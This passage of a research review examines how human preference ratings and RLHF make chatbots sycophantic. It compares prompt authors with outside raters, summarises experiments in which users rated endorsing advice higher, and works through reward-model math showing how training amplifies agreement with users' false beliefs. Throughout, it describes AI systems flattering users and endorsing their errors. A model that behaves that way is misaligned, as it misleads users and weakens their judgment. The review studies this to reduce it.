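The datasets differ most on invalid claims in conversations about moral or interpersonal matters, where Chatbot Arena has a large margin of 23.4 points. The visitors' personal involvement might explain it. The people who wrote the prompts in HH-RLHF also rated the replies, but they were paid to keep a conversation going, while a visitor to Chatbot Arena might have been asking about her own marriage. Another result is consistent with this explanation. As claims became more consequential, the margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9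 in HH-RLHF. People with real problems might want agreement most when a lot depends on the answer, and people with invented problems would have no such reason to want it.

This explanation is speculative, and the figures for invalid claims are less certain than they look. The researchers report categories with as few as about 100 comparisons, where a margin could easily be off by 14 points in either direction. If these categories were that small, +3.4 and −2.3 would be indistinguishable from zero, though +23.4 would not be. The categories also appear to be based on the worst claim in a conversation. If a woman made a fair complaint about her husband and also repeated a false claim about vaccines, the conversation would count as both interpersonal and invalid.

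Chatbot Arena also differs from the other datasets in ways that have nothing to do with who wrote the prompts:

- Its two replies usually come from different models. A visitor who votes for the more capable model also votes for however much that model happens to agree with people, whether or not she cares about agreement.
- It has the largest share of users who signal that they don't want to hear disagreement, and such users preferred agreement more strongly.
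- It gives voters no criteria, whereas Anthropic told its workers that "lying isn't helpful".

Community Alignment differs in its raters, their pay and its use of deliberately varied replies. Its small margin doesn't seem to be due to language, since the margin was 0.7 points in the English part alone.

The more basic problem for the conjecture is that prompt authors did at least some of the rating in all three datasets, so none of them shows what outside raters would have chosen. Community Alignment includes opening prompts that the raters didn't write, and it has the smallest margin, as the conjecture would predict, but the datasets differ in so many other ways that this is very weak evidence. A proper test would show the same pairs of replies to the prompt author and to several outside raters. A weaker test would compare the opening prompts in Community Alignment that raters wrote with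 those they didn't. The same people rated both kinds, but the prompts themselves would still differ.

One result counts against a crude version of the conjecture, in which people always choose the reply that matches their belief. When visitors to Chatbot Arena made invalid claims but seemed open to criticism, they slightly preferred the less agreeable reply (a margin of −3.5). The effect is again small, and the category may be small too. The corresponding margins in HH-RLHF and Community Alignment were positive.

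### What outside raters miss

If prompt authors' ratings carry this risk, a developer could hire outside raters instead, but outsiders may not be able to tell how a conversation went for the person who was in it.

In *Online vs Offline*, Svikhnushina and Pu (2024) started from 1,920 conversations between crowdworkers and four chatbots designed for empathetic conversation. The workers had rated the chatbots immediately after talking to them, on qualities such as politeness, empathy and whether the replies made sense. Outside raters then read the transcripts and answered the same questions, with three raters for each task. For individual conversations, the outsiders' scores correlated with the participants' at only 0.32. The participants' scores also differed depending on whether the conversation was about a happy or an unhappy event, but the outsiders' scores did not differ significantly.

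Svikhnushina and Pu conclude that outside ratings are a poor substitute for those of participants. But the outsiders' agreement with one another was only between 0.05 and 0.11, barely above chance, and raters who agree so little among themselves can't agree closely with anyone else. GPT-4 read the same conversations, with detailed instructions, and its scores correlated with the participants' at 0.58. So the transcripts contained a lot of information about the participants' experience that the human outsiders didn't use. Some of the gap between participants and outsiders must come from careless or inconsistent rating rather than from anything that only a participant could know.

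Each participant also acted out an assigned emotion and situation for six turns. They knew what it was like to talk to the chatbot, but they lacked the private knowledge and interest of someone with a real problem. The study compares taking part in a conversation with reading it, which is only one part of having a personal stake.

When Svikhnushina and Pu compared average scores for each chatbot instead of scores for single conversations, the correlation between outsiders and participants rose to 0.97. Outside raters may therefore be good enough for deciding which of several chatbots people like best. But RLHF needs more than a ranking of chatbots, because a reward model learns from choices between individual replies.

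Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025), in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, came closer to real involvement. They had 39 crowdworkers hold 314 conversations with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1. In half, the worker described an emotional experience of their own, such as a surprise birthday party, and in the other half they asked about an assigned topic, such as the history of the piano. Three outside raters then judged 96 of the conversations and were told to put themselves in the user's position.

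The instructions didn't help much. Outsiders' and users' ratings of how much they liked a conversation correlated at 0.14 for the emotional conversations and 0.35 for the informational ones. With about 50 conversations of each kind, the difference could be chance, though one would expect outsiders to do worse on emotional subjects.

Users and outsiders also disagreed about whether the chatbot talked like the user. Users who thought it did tended to like the conversation more, with a correlation of 0.75 in the emotional conversations and 0.67 in the others. In one conversation about tax returns, the user started out rather formally and the chatbot kept answering with "huh". The user rated the similarity of style 2 out of 5, and the outsiders rated it 4.33 on average. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the user noticed having to adapt to the chatbot, while the outsiders saw that the two ended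 up talking alike.

If users inflated their ratings because the conversation was about them, their scores should be consistently higher than the outsiders', as they were for biased reviewers in the study of grant committees. In the emotional conversations, where users were most involved, the averages were almost the same (3.47 for users and 3.50 for outsiders). In the informational ones, users gave higher scores (3.96 against 3.56). This comparison is rough, because the outsiders rated fewer than a third of the conversations, which the researchers had picked to cover the full range of style scores, but it gives no sign that talking about themselves made users more generous. A personal stake in the answer would probably matter most when the chatbot tells users they are wrong, which it had little reason to do in these conversations.

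### Authors' emotions

Studies of conversations have no independent record of what the user thought or felt. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, got closer to one by having 123 American social media users label a total of 729 of their own recent posts as neutral or with the emotions they expressed, from a list of 27. Six outsiders then tried to identify the writer's emotions. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed in at least two of these.

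The outsiders were bad at identifying the author's emotions, and agreement between their majority choice and the author's label ranged from κ = 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. They did well when the author used words like "happy" or "thank you" and poorly when the text gave few clues. One author introduced a pet dove called Toki in two short sentences and marked the post as expressing love, excitement and optimism, but a stranger could hardly have guessed all three.

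Outsiders who resembled the author did slightly better than the others. Their F1 score, which penalises both missed emotions and wrongly added ones, was 0.32, compared with 0.28 for the others (1 would be perfect). This difference helps in interpreting the hate speech studies, which had no independent standard for deciding who was right. Here the author's own label is the standard, and outsiders who resembled the author came closer to it even though they had no evident interest in the answer. So group members probably do draw on some knowledge when they judge a text, though the effect in this study was small.

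As with the chatbots for empathetic conversation, language models did better than the human outsiders, with an F1 score of 0.40. Telling them the author's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference. Some authors marked their own posts as neutral when the wording was plainly emotional, and Li and colleagues suspected that some of the labels were careless. They kept these labels because nobody else can check what an author felt.

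### Being understood and being right

People are the best judges of whether a chatbot has understood them. They know what they meant, how they felt, and which facts they left out of the prompt. An outside rater has to guess these things, and in these studies outside raters guessed poorly even when the researchers told them to imagine being the user.

Writing down a belief doesn't help a user judge whether it is true. Chatbot Arena provides some evidence of this. Chiang and colleagues had experts judge some of the pairs of replies that visitors had voted on, and the experts agreed with the visitors 72% to 83% of the time. The experts agreed with one another somewhat more often, and the researchers attributed the difference mostly to visitors who made mistakes or missed factual errors. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, though they could have checked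 the links by clicking on them.

Neither result shows that people who write prompts favour replies that suit them. The visitors may just have known less than the experts, and Anthropic didn't expect its workers to check facts. But whether the asker is self-interested or hasty, a developer will get a better judgment on questions of fact from an outside rater with the time and knowledge to check the answer.

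A man who asks for advice after missing his sister's wedding can judge whether a reply reflects his situation accurately, but not whether his sister is overreacting. An outside rater has only his side to go on. If the man picks the reassuring reply, the developer can't tell whether he chose it because it fit his situation or because it excused him.

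## Experiments on raters who are personally involved

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments in which 2,405 people in the United States received advice about a quarrel and then rated how good it was. About a third of them discussed a real quarrel of their own, so they had a personal stake in the advice. The researchers registered their analysis plans in advance and, in each experiment, randomly assigned participants to receive advice that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions.

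### Advice about a quarrel

In two of the experiments, participants only imagined that they had been in a quarrel and had asked r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum, whether they had behaved badly. The researchers used four dilemmas in which the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong but an answer from the model GPT-4o had favoured them. Each participant read one dilemma and one reply, then answered questions from the poster's point of view. The researchers also randomised the reply's tone (warm and informal, or neutral and machine-like) in the first experiment, and whether they presented it as a person's or an AI's in the second.

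In the third experiment, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had checked that the endorsing chatbot took users' side about as often as leading commercial models do. The table shows how much endorsement changed participants' answers, in points on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined conflict (tone also varied) | Imagined conflict (source also varied) | Real conflict |
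|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Among people with real conflicts, endorsement raised the quality rating by about half a point (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.66) and their belief that they were right by about a full point. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had received disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. A warmer tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Participants rated replies higher when they thought a person had written them, but were swayed no more than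 when they thought an AI had.

People in these experiments preferred endorsement when the quarrel was their own. But the experiments randomised only the style of the advice, not the rater's involvement, so they can't show that involvement caused the preference. Strangers reading the same conversations might also have rated the endorsing chatbot higher, if only because it is more pleasant to read. Researchers could test this by having strangers rate the transcripts too. If endorsement added 0.46 points to participants' ratings and a hypothetical 0.10 to strangers', involvement would account for the remaining 0.36.

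The closest available comparison of involved and uninvolved raters is between real and imagined conflicts, and it doesn't support the idea that involvement increases the preference for endorsement. Endorsement raised quality ratings less when the conflict was real. But the experiments differed in too many ways for this to be more than weak evidence. Participants with imagined conflicts read one written reply, while those with real conflicts had a whole conversation. People who had lived through a conflict had presumably also made up their minds about it to some extent. And the participants with imagined conflicts weren't really outsiders, because the researchers had asked them to take the person's side.

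It is also hard to tell how much of the preference came from self-interest. The imagined quarrels had an independent standard, the forum's verdict, and participants gave higher ratings to the reply that contradicted it. The real quarrels had no such standard, and Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explained in a preprint of the same paper that they deliberately asked participants to recall ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts. Some participants had probably behaved reasonably, but the other chatbot was set up to disapprove of their conduct, so a person who knew the facts would have been right to rate it lower.

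The experiments had no neutral condition either, because participants often took neutral replies as quiet approval. The half-point difference in quality ratings could therefore mean that people reward endorsement, that they punish disapproval, or both.

Participants also rated the advice after it had changed their minds. If a chatbot has just persuaded someone that he did nothing wrong, he will naturally think it judged the matter well. This is a problem for any developer who asks users to rate a conversation when it ends, though probably a smaller one when raters see two opposing replies side by side, as they do in most preference data.

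### Whether people notice

Participants called the endorsing and the disapproving chatbots objective at the same rate, according to Stanford (2026), where most of the researchers work. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) reports something similar for problem-solving tasks. Novices who worked with a sycophantic chatbot were largely unaware of how its agreement affected the help they got, although many could describe overly agreeable chatbots they had encountered elsewhere.

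People notice flattery when they are asked about it in a questionnaire. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots designed to be sycophantic as 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than others, a very large difference for a psychological study. They noticed uncritical agreement in conversations about moral questions as well as personal ones.

These results are compatible if people can tell that a chatbot is agreeing with them but don't think of agreement as bias. Experiments on political conversations suggest the same. As PsyPost reported in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, participants tended to see sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Validation made the conversations enjoyable, while a one-sided choice of facts made people's attitudes more extreme. If raters don't see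 agreement as bias, a developer can't remove the effect just by telling them to choose the more objective reply.

### How much agreement people want

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot that presented several perspectives without taking a side. A second pass by the model removed any remaining validating language. In one experiment, 391 people described a personal situation on which they wanted advice, then discussed it with a randomly assigned chatbot, either sycophantic or neutral. Those given the sycophantic chatbot rated it higher for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and for making them feel valued (0.73). Ratings for practical advice and new perspectives did not detectably differ (0.07).

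In another experiment, 500 people each had three short conversations about a situation of their own, one each with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. The researchers hid which was which and randomised the order. When asked which chatbot they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. The reported test statistic implies that about 25% and 20% chose the other two.

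People who chose the sycophantic chatbot tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice, and those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to call its advice the most objective. So at least some people see a difference in objectivity when they can compare chatbots directly, and many of them still prefer one that agrees with them.

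This suggests that a developer might get less flattery by asking raters which reply is more useful rather than which they prefer. But the distinction didn't hold up in a longer experiment. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots or to none, and those with a chatbot held 12 conversations over three weeks about questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship. Users of the sycophantic chatbot consistently rated their conversations as more helpful than the other users did.

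The neutral condition also casts some doubt on whether endorsement affects how people judge a quarrel. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that participants did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, after one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot than after one with a neutral chatbot. Some of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found may have arisen because disapproval made people humbler, though the two teams asked different questions.

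Two other studies suggest that people's appetite for agreement has a limit. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, had about 1,000 people read scenarios about conflicts at work or in private life, each followed by a reply at one of five levels:

- critical, which questions the user's view
- neutral
- affirmative, which is polite and mildly supportive
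- sycophantic, which praises the user and takes their side
- hyper-sycophantic, which glorifies the user's view.

Raters trusted the AI more and thought it more competent when its replies were neutral or affirmative than when they were critical, but both measures fell when the replies became sycophantic. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too flattering, which also suggests a limit to how much flattery users want.

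A rise followed by a fall is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' results, because they compared only two kinds of advice and could not have detected a peak between them. But Yu and Rau's participants read about other people's conflicts, and the paper describes no random assignment. The drop in trust and competence was somewhat milder for some personal relationship conflicts, and in those conflicts the most extreme flattery seemed warmer than ordinary sycophancy. People whose own relationship is at issue might therefore tolerate more flattery than these readers did, which would be an effect of involvement. No experiment covered here tested this by giving all five levels of reply to both the people in the conflict and strangers.

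In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found a levelling-off rather than a fall. They compared an unmodified GPT-5.4-mini with three versions instructed to adopt an objective, a mildly sycophantic or a strongly sycophantic persona. On a test in which a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective persona finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the unmodified model 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic persona 8.7%.

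The researchers then randomly assigned each of 200 people to one of the four chatbots to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. Participants rated the objective persona lower than the others for respect and satisfaction, and trusted it less than the unmodified model (3.73 against 4.26 on a five-point scale). The sycophantic personas did no better than the unmodified model, perhaps because that model was already quite sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated views more than 70% of the time on three benchmarks.

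These participants had a mild stake, since they were defending their own opinions. But the study doesn't show that they preferred wrong answers, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on separate test questions and the policy questions had no correct answer. The personas differed in tone as well as in how often they agreed, so participants may have objected to how the objective persona phrased its disagreement. In a second experiment, 198 people got feedback on their own emails. Those with the objective persona expanded their drafts the most, but the finished emails were not detectably better, so low approval doesn't necessarily mean that people were rejecting better help.

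Cheng and colleagues conclude that because users prefer sycophantic models, developers have little reason to make them less so. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. In that experiment, an ordinary model used measurably sycophantic language, yet people who consulted it made more accurate choices on questions with a right answer, and their choices became more alike. A more sycophantic version weakened this convergence. The researchers found little evidence that users' choice of model pushes developers toward more distorting flattery. They say the result might differ in politics or in conflicts between groups, and Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest that personal advice may be another exception. The general pattern resembles the one in the preference datasets, where raters leaned only slightly toward agreement overall.

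### Bringing a rater's experience to mind

In all of these experiments, participants had a stake or imagined one from the start. Munir and colleagues instead tried to make people more aware of the experience they already had. In the interview arm of their study, raters first read a short story about a local dispute, such as a town meeting about housing for migrants. A chatbot then asked up to five questions about their own relation to the topic, and a model turned their answers into a first-person account of about 170 words, which raters could reread while they judged the posts.

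Interviewed raters saw more harm on average than the others. "Clearly harmful", the top of the five-point scale, made up 17.3% of their labels, compared with 9.5% for raters who were not interviewed. Agreement among raters was close to chance in both groups, but lower in the interviewed group (0.066 against 0.111, where 1 would be perfect). People recruited for their direct experience rated harm no differently from other people, but said the posts felt more relevant to them.

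The interview affected raters without the relevant experience slightly more than those with it (0.40 points against 0.28). To find out why, Munir and colleagues examined 240 of the explanations that raters wrote for their labels. Of the explanations written after an interview, 51% appealed to the rater's own life, group or familiarity with such talk, compared with 21% of those written without one. Raters often drew on something the recruiters hadn't asked about. For example, some with no direct experience of the gender and sexuality topic referred to their class or the region where they grew up.

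Munir and colleagues infer that a rater's background influences their ratings more when they are thinking about it. If they are right, studies that compare raters by the demographic boxes they ticked may underestimate this influence, because a Muslim rater working quickly through hundreds of comments may not be thinking about being Muslim.

The researchers caution that raters may have guessed what was wanted. The drop in agreement is weaker evidence against this than it seems, because agreement would also fall if some raters acted on the guess and others ignored it.

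Differences between topics are better evidence that raters weren't guessing what the researchers wanted. Interviewed raters saw much more harm in posts about religion (3.33 against 2.53), but not in posts about gender (2.88 against 2.94), where their labels became more varied instead. A general wish to please should have raised both scores. But only 24 people rated each set of posts, and Munir and colleagues present the comparison as purely descriptive.

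The results from Munir and colleagues also call for caution because they compare separate groups of people, and the main text does not describe random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start. The researchers wrote the posts so that people with relevant experience would plausibly read them differently from others, and they regard their results as an upper limit on the effect an interview would have with ordinary material. A language model wrote the personal accounts, so raters may have been responding partly to its version of their lives.

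The study doesn't show whether the interviewed raters were more accurate. Their explanations suggest that they used more of what they knew, and some cited their own background as a reason to rate a post less harmful. But recalling an insult might also make a person more inclined to see another one.

### Raters who know that they are training a model

A rater with no connection to a text can still care about what a model learns from the rating. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) gave randomly chosen participants this kind of stake, using the ultimatum game from economics. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other can accept the split or refuse it, which leaves both with nothing. People often refuse offers they consider unfair, even though accepting any offer above zero would earn them more money.

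Each participant responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6, half from an AI and half supposedly from other people. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid 5% of what the participant had earned in it. Refusing a $3 offer therefore cost 15 cents, and only if the computer picked that round.

In the first experiment, the researchers told a random half of 213 participants that their choices would train an AI they would play against in a later session for higher bonuses. These participants refused more of the unfair offers ($3 or less) than the control group. They could have been giving up money to earn more later, because an AI that had learned to make fair offers would pay them more in the next session.

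The second experiment tested this explanation by adding a group who learned that their choices would train an AI that other participants would face but they themselves never would. They too refused more unfair offers than the control group, giving up a little money to influence how the AI would treat strangers. They refused about as many as the people who were training an AI for themselves (p = 0.69 for the difference).

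The participants' stake here is in the model's future behaviour. All three groups received the same kinds of offers and had the same money at risk in the game, but they differed in whether participants believed their choices would also affect an AI. Because the researchers assigned that belief at random, the study supports the claim that thinking a model will learn from them causes people to judge differently. The experiments on quarrels can't support a causal claim of this kind.

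Participants may have had motives besides a wish for fair AI. In every round, the training groups saw a picture of a webcam with a note that the offer was being used to train AI. The control group didn't, so some participants in the training groups may have acted on principle because they felt watched. Treiman and colleagues also suggest that participants training an AI for strangers may have expected strangers to return the favour. They point out that people might behave differently if more money were at stake, and that participants were never told how the AI would learn, so they could only assume that refusing an offer would teach it to make fairer ones.

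In RLHF, raters usually know that their choices will train a model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites Treiman's work as evidence that raters sometimes override their own judgment to teach a model the norms they want it to have. For instance, a rater who enjoys crude jokes might choose the polite reply because she thinks a chatbot used by children should be polite. Her choice reflects her opinion about chatbots rather than her taste, but the reward model is trained on it like any other preference.

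Even an outside rater is not entirely disinterested. Someone rating an answer to a stranger's question about immigration has no part in the stranger's life, but may care a great deal about what a popular chatbot tells millions of people on the subject. Replacing prompt authors with outside raters would not remove this stake.

The same kind of stake could also work against flattery. Participants in the experiments on quarrels rated advice as its recipients. If the researchers had told them that their ratings would teach a chatbot how to advise other people, some might have marked down replies that excused them, just as Treiman and colleagues' participants turned down money in the ultimatum game. But that game differs greatly from advice about a marriage, and no study described here has tested this possibility.

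The effect can outlast the training. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the same game, which again found that people changed their choices whether or not they stood to benefit. The researchers then invited participants back and told them that their choices would no longer train anything. Those who had trained an AI before continued to play as if they still were, which the researchers attribute to habit. Telling experienced raters that no model will learn from their answers may therefore not be enough to find out what they like for themselves.

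## How a leaning in the ratings passes into the model

A toxicity classifier learns to reproduce raters' labels, so any leaning in the labels should carry over at roughly its original size. If 70% of raters call a comment toxic, a well-trained classifier scores it near 0.70. A chatbot trained with RLHF learns to produce the answers that score highest rather than to match the raters' split, so a modest majority among raters can become near-unanimity in the chatbot's answers. Shapira and colleagues worked out when RLHF amplifies agreement with a user's false belief in this way.

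### From votes to rewards

A reward model has to turn choices between replies into a number for each reply. Developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two replies, and σ converts the gap between them into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and a wide gap gives a probability close to 0 or 1.

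In training, each comparison adds a loss of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is large when the rejected reply has the higher reward. Suppose 100 raters compare a reply that agrees with a user's false belief and a reply that corrects it, and 70 choose the agreeing one. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probability of choosing the agreeing reply is 70%, which requires its reward to be higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If 90 raters chose it, the gap would be about 2.20, and if the raters split evenly, there would be no gap.

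A reply that 70% of raters choose gets the same advantage whether they choose it because they know it is right or because it flatters them.

The formula also assumes that preferences combine in a fixed way. If 60% of raters prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the formula implies that 69% prefer A to C. Real raters' preferences may not follow this pattern, and the reward model then fits them only as closely as the formula allows.

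### From rewards to answers

The next step changes the chatbot. Shapira and colleagues use the standard objective, in which training maximises the average reward minus a charge for moving away from the base model (here, the chatbot as it was before this step). The charge is 1/β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A larger β makes moving cheaper, so β represents how hard the developer pushes for reward. The best possible solution has a simple form:

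new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

Training therefore reweights answers that the base model could already give. A trait becomes more common exactly when answers with it have a higher average weight, exp(β × reward), than answers without it. The paper's first theorem gives the size of the change as the covariance between the trait and this weight, divided by the average weight. When β is small, the trait becomes more common if answers with it have a higher average reward.

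Suppose a user states a false belief, and the base model agrees with it 30% of the time. Let β be 5, and let all agreeing replies have one reward and all correcting replies another. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by the raters' odds of preferring agreement raised to the power β. The table applies this to three groups of raters with invented preferences.

| Raters | Prefer the agreeing reply | Reward gap | Agreement after training |
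|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt authors only | 70% | 0.85 | 97% |
| Equal mix of both | 60% | 0.41 | 76% |
| Outside raters only | 50% | 0 | 30% |

For the prompt authors, the old odds are 3 to 7 and the raters' odds are 7 to 3. Raising 7/3 to the fifth power gives about 69, and multiplying the old odds by 69 gives new odds of roughly 30 to 1. A 20-percentage-point difference between the two groups of raters becomes a 67-point difference between two chatbots. Replacing half of the authors with outsiders removes less than a third of that difference.

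The result depends heavily on β. With β = 1, training on the authors' ratings would raise agreement only to 50%. The result also depends on the base model. If that model agreed with the false belief in only one of a thousand answers, the authors' ratings would raise agreement to about 6%, because training would have few agreeing answers to work with. Shapira and colleagues make the same point more generally: a model that is confident of the facts whatever the user thinks has little room to become sycophantic.

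By the same arithmetic, training can also reduce sycophancy. If outside raters chose the agreeing reply 45% of the time, as in the earlier example of the 10%-brain myth, the model's rate of agreement would fall from 30% to about 14%.

Rewards vary within each type of reply, and rare answers with very high rewards can reverse the outcome. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every agreeing reply earns a reward of 1, while nine in ten correcting replies earn 0 and the tenth, an excellent one, earns 2. Agreement has the higher average (1 against 0.2), and with β = 1 it rises from 30% to 42%. With β = 5 it falls to 3%, because harder training concentrates on the excellent corrections. The paper contains a general version of this example. Gentle training can therefore make a chatbot more sycophantic while harder training on the same rewards makes it less so, or the other way round.

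Shapira and colleagues reach a similar result for best-of-N, a method that leaves the chatbot unchanged. The developer draws N answers and shows the user the one with the highest reward. Only the order of the rewards matters, so the size of the raters' majority makes no difference. In the example with equal rewards within each type, agreeing replies always rank first even if just 51% of raters prefer agreement. With ten draws, the user then gets an agreeing reply 97% of the time, because a correction is shown only if all ten answers are corrections.

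### The comparisons that carry a leaning

Only some comparisons can teach a reward model to favour agreement. Choosing between two agreeing replies shows which is better written, but not whether agreeing beats correcting. Shapira and colleagues therefore measure raters' leaning on mixed pairs, which contain one reply of each kind. Their bias statistic for a prompt is

B = average over mixed pairs of ln[P / (1 − P)]

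where P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing reply. In the table above, B is the same as the reward gap. More generally, if the raters' preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, B equals the difference between the average rewards of agreeing and correcting replies. A positive B on a false belief therefore means that gentle training will increase agreement.

The share of comparisons that agreeing replies win doesn't determine the sign of B. If nine in ten agreeing replies beat corrections 60% of the time, and the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time, agreeing replies win 54% of all mixed pairs. B is still slightly negative (−0.09), because a 1% win rate is much further from even in log-odds than a 60% win rate. B can also have the wrong sign if preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. Shapira and colleagues prove that its sign is reliable only when B exceeds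 a margin that grows with the misfit.

Raters can pass a leaning on to a model only if the replies they compare differ in the relevant way. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 language models on prompts where people's values differ and drew four answers to each, the most that developers usually show a rater. In 60% to 80% of cases, none of the four expressed traditional values, or none expressed values centred on survival and security. A rater who held the missing values could not have chosen an answer that expressed them. The same would apply to sycophancy, because a rater who wants agreement can't reward it if every reply shown corrects their false belief.

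The theorems assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can give any reply any reward, and training that exactly reaches the reweighted distribution. In practice, data are finite and training stops early. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that training may also exploit flaws in a reward model, which could alter the predicted effects.

The theory also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real reward model generalises across prompts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raised a possibility that the theory therefore leaves out: a model might learn to agree in general from cases where agreement was justified.

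### A test with public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement. Some of their prompts were factual questions to which a user had added a wrong guess, for example that muscle turns into fat without exercise. In others, the user challenged the chatbot's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. The researchers then scored all the replies with public reward models that other developers had trained on human preferences.

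Agreeing replies had a higher average reward than truthful ones on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, and the share was similar for three reward models with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. Truthful replies therefore scored higher on most prompts, which fits the weak overall preference for agreement in the public preference datasets.

The researchers next applied best-of-N to a different chatbot. As N grew, the chatbot agreed with users' errors more often on prompts where the reward favored agreement and less often on the others, as the theory predicts. A version of that chatbot trained by reinforcement learning also agreed with users' errors more often than the version it started from, across all prompts combined.

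The best-of-N result partly follows from the test's design, since the same reward model sorted the prompts into groups and then picked the answers. It does show that a tilt measured on replies written to specific instructions carries over to a different model's ordinary replies. But the two instructions may have produced different tones as well as different positions, so some of the tilt could reflect a preference for encouraging language. The test also starts with reward models that are already trained, so it can't show whether the tilt came from raters who shared the misconception, raters who were being kind, or something else in the data.

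### A penalty for agreement

If the ratings can't be fixed, a developer could correct the reward instead. Shapira and colleagues look for the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. Among all chatbots that agree with such beliefs no more often than the base model, they choose the one closest (in KL divergence) to the chatbot that ordinary training would produce. They prove that exactly one chatbot is closest, and that a developer can produce it by subtracting a fixed amount λ from the reward of every agreeing reply to a given prompt.

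The size of λ follows from the reweighting formula. Let m₁ be the average of exp(β × reward) among agreeing replies and m₀ the average among correcting ones. Subtracting λ multiplies the first average by exp(−βλ). Agreement stays at its old level when the two averages are equal, so exp(−βλ) × m₁ = m₀, which gives

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)

or zero if m₁ is already the smaller. In the worked example, m₁/m₀ is (7/3)⁵ for the prompt authors, so λ is ln(7/3), the same 0.85 that their votes had added. Subtracting it brings agreement back from 97% to 30%. The mixed group needs a penalty of 0.41, and the outside raters need none. The penalty leaves the order of rewards within each type of reply alone, so training can still favour a clear correction over a muddled one.

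But the penalty only restores the base model's 30% agreement rate. It also requires the developer to know which beliefs are false and which replies agree with them. Suppose the developer mistakenly applied it to a true belief that the base model endorsed 90% of the time, and raters had no leaning either way. Agreement would drop to about 12%. Prompt authors often know things that outsiders don't, so such mistakes would discard the best part of their judgment.

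Shapira and colleagues did not train a chatbot with the penalty. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. A developer would probably use a single penalty for all prompts, which would be too strong for some and too weak for others.

### Toxicity classifiers trained on different raters

Training experiments can show whether raters' leanings pass into real models, such as classifiers. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) first had 857 Americans rate eight groups, including women, Muslims and communists, on traits such as friendliness and intelligence. The participants then labelled 56 social media posts that mentioned these groups. They applied about 3% more hate speech labels to posts about a group for each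 extra point of perceived competence on an eight-point scale. The researchers suggest that people tend to overlook attacks on groups they consider incompetent.

Their classifier experiment used different raters and a different measure of stereotypes. Eighteen trained research assistants had labelled 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. The researchers repeatedly trained a classifier on a random 80% of the posts and tested it on the rest. To measure stereotypes, they used word vectors, lists of numbers that represent how words occur together in Wikipedia, and calculated how close each group's name was to words for warmth and competence. The classifiers made more errors on groups whose names were further from these words, both flagging more harmless posts about them and missing more hateful ones.

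This is weak evidence that raters' stereotypes passed into the classifiers. The researchers built the classifiers on BERT, a language model that had already learned from a large amount of ordinary text and could have absorbed the stereotypes there. They also counted an error whenever a classifier departed from the raters' majority label, so a classifier that copied the raters' prejudices perfectly would have made no errors. The research assistants may simply have disagreed more about posts on these groups, which would have made the labels harder to learn.

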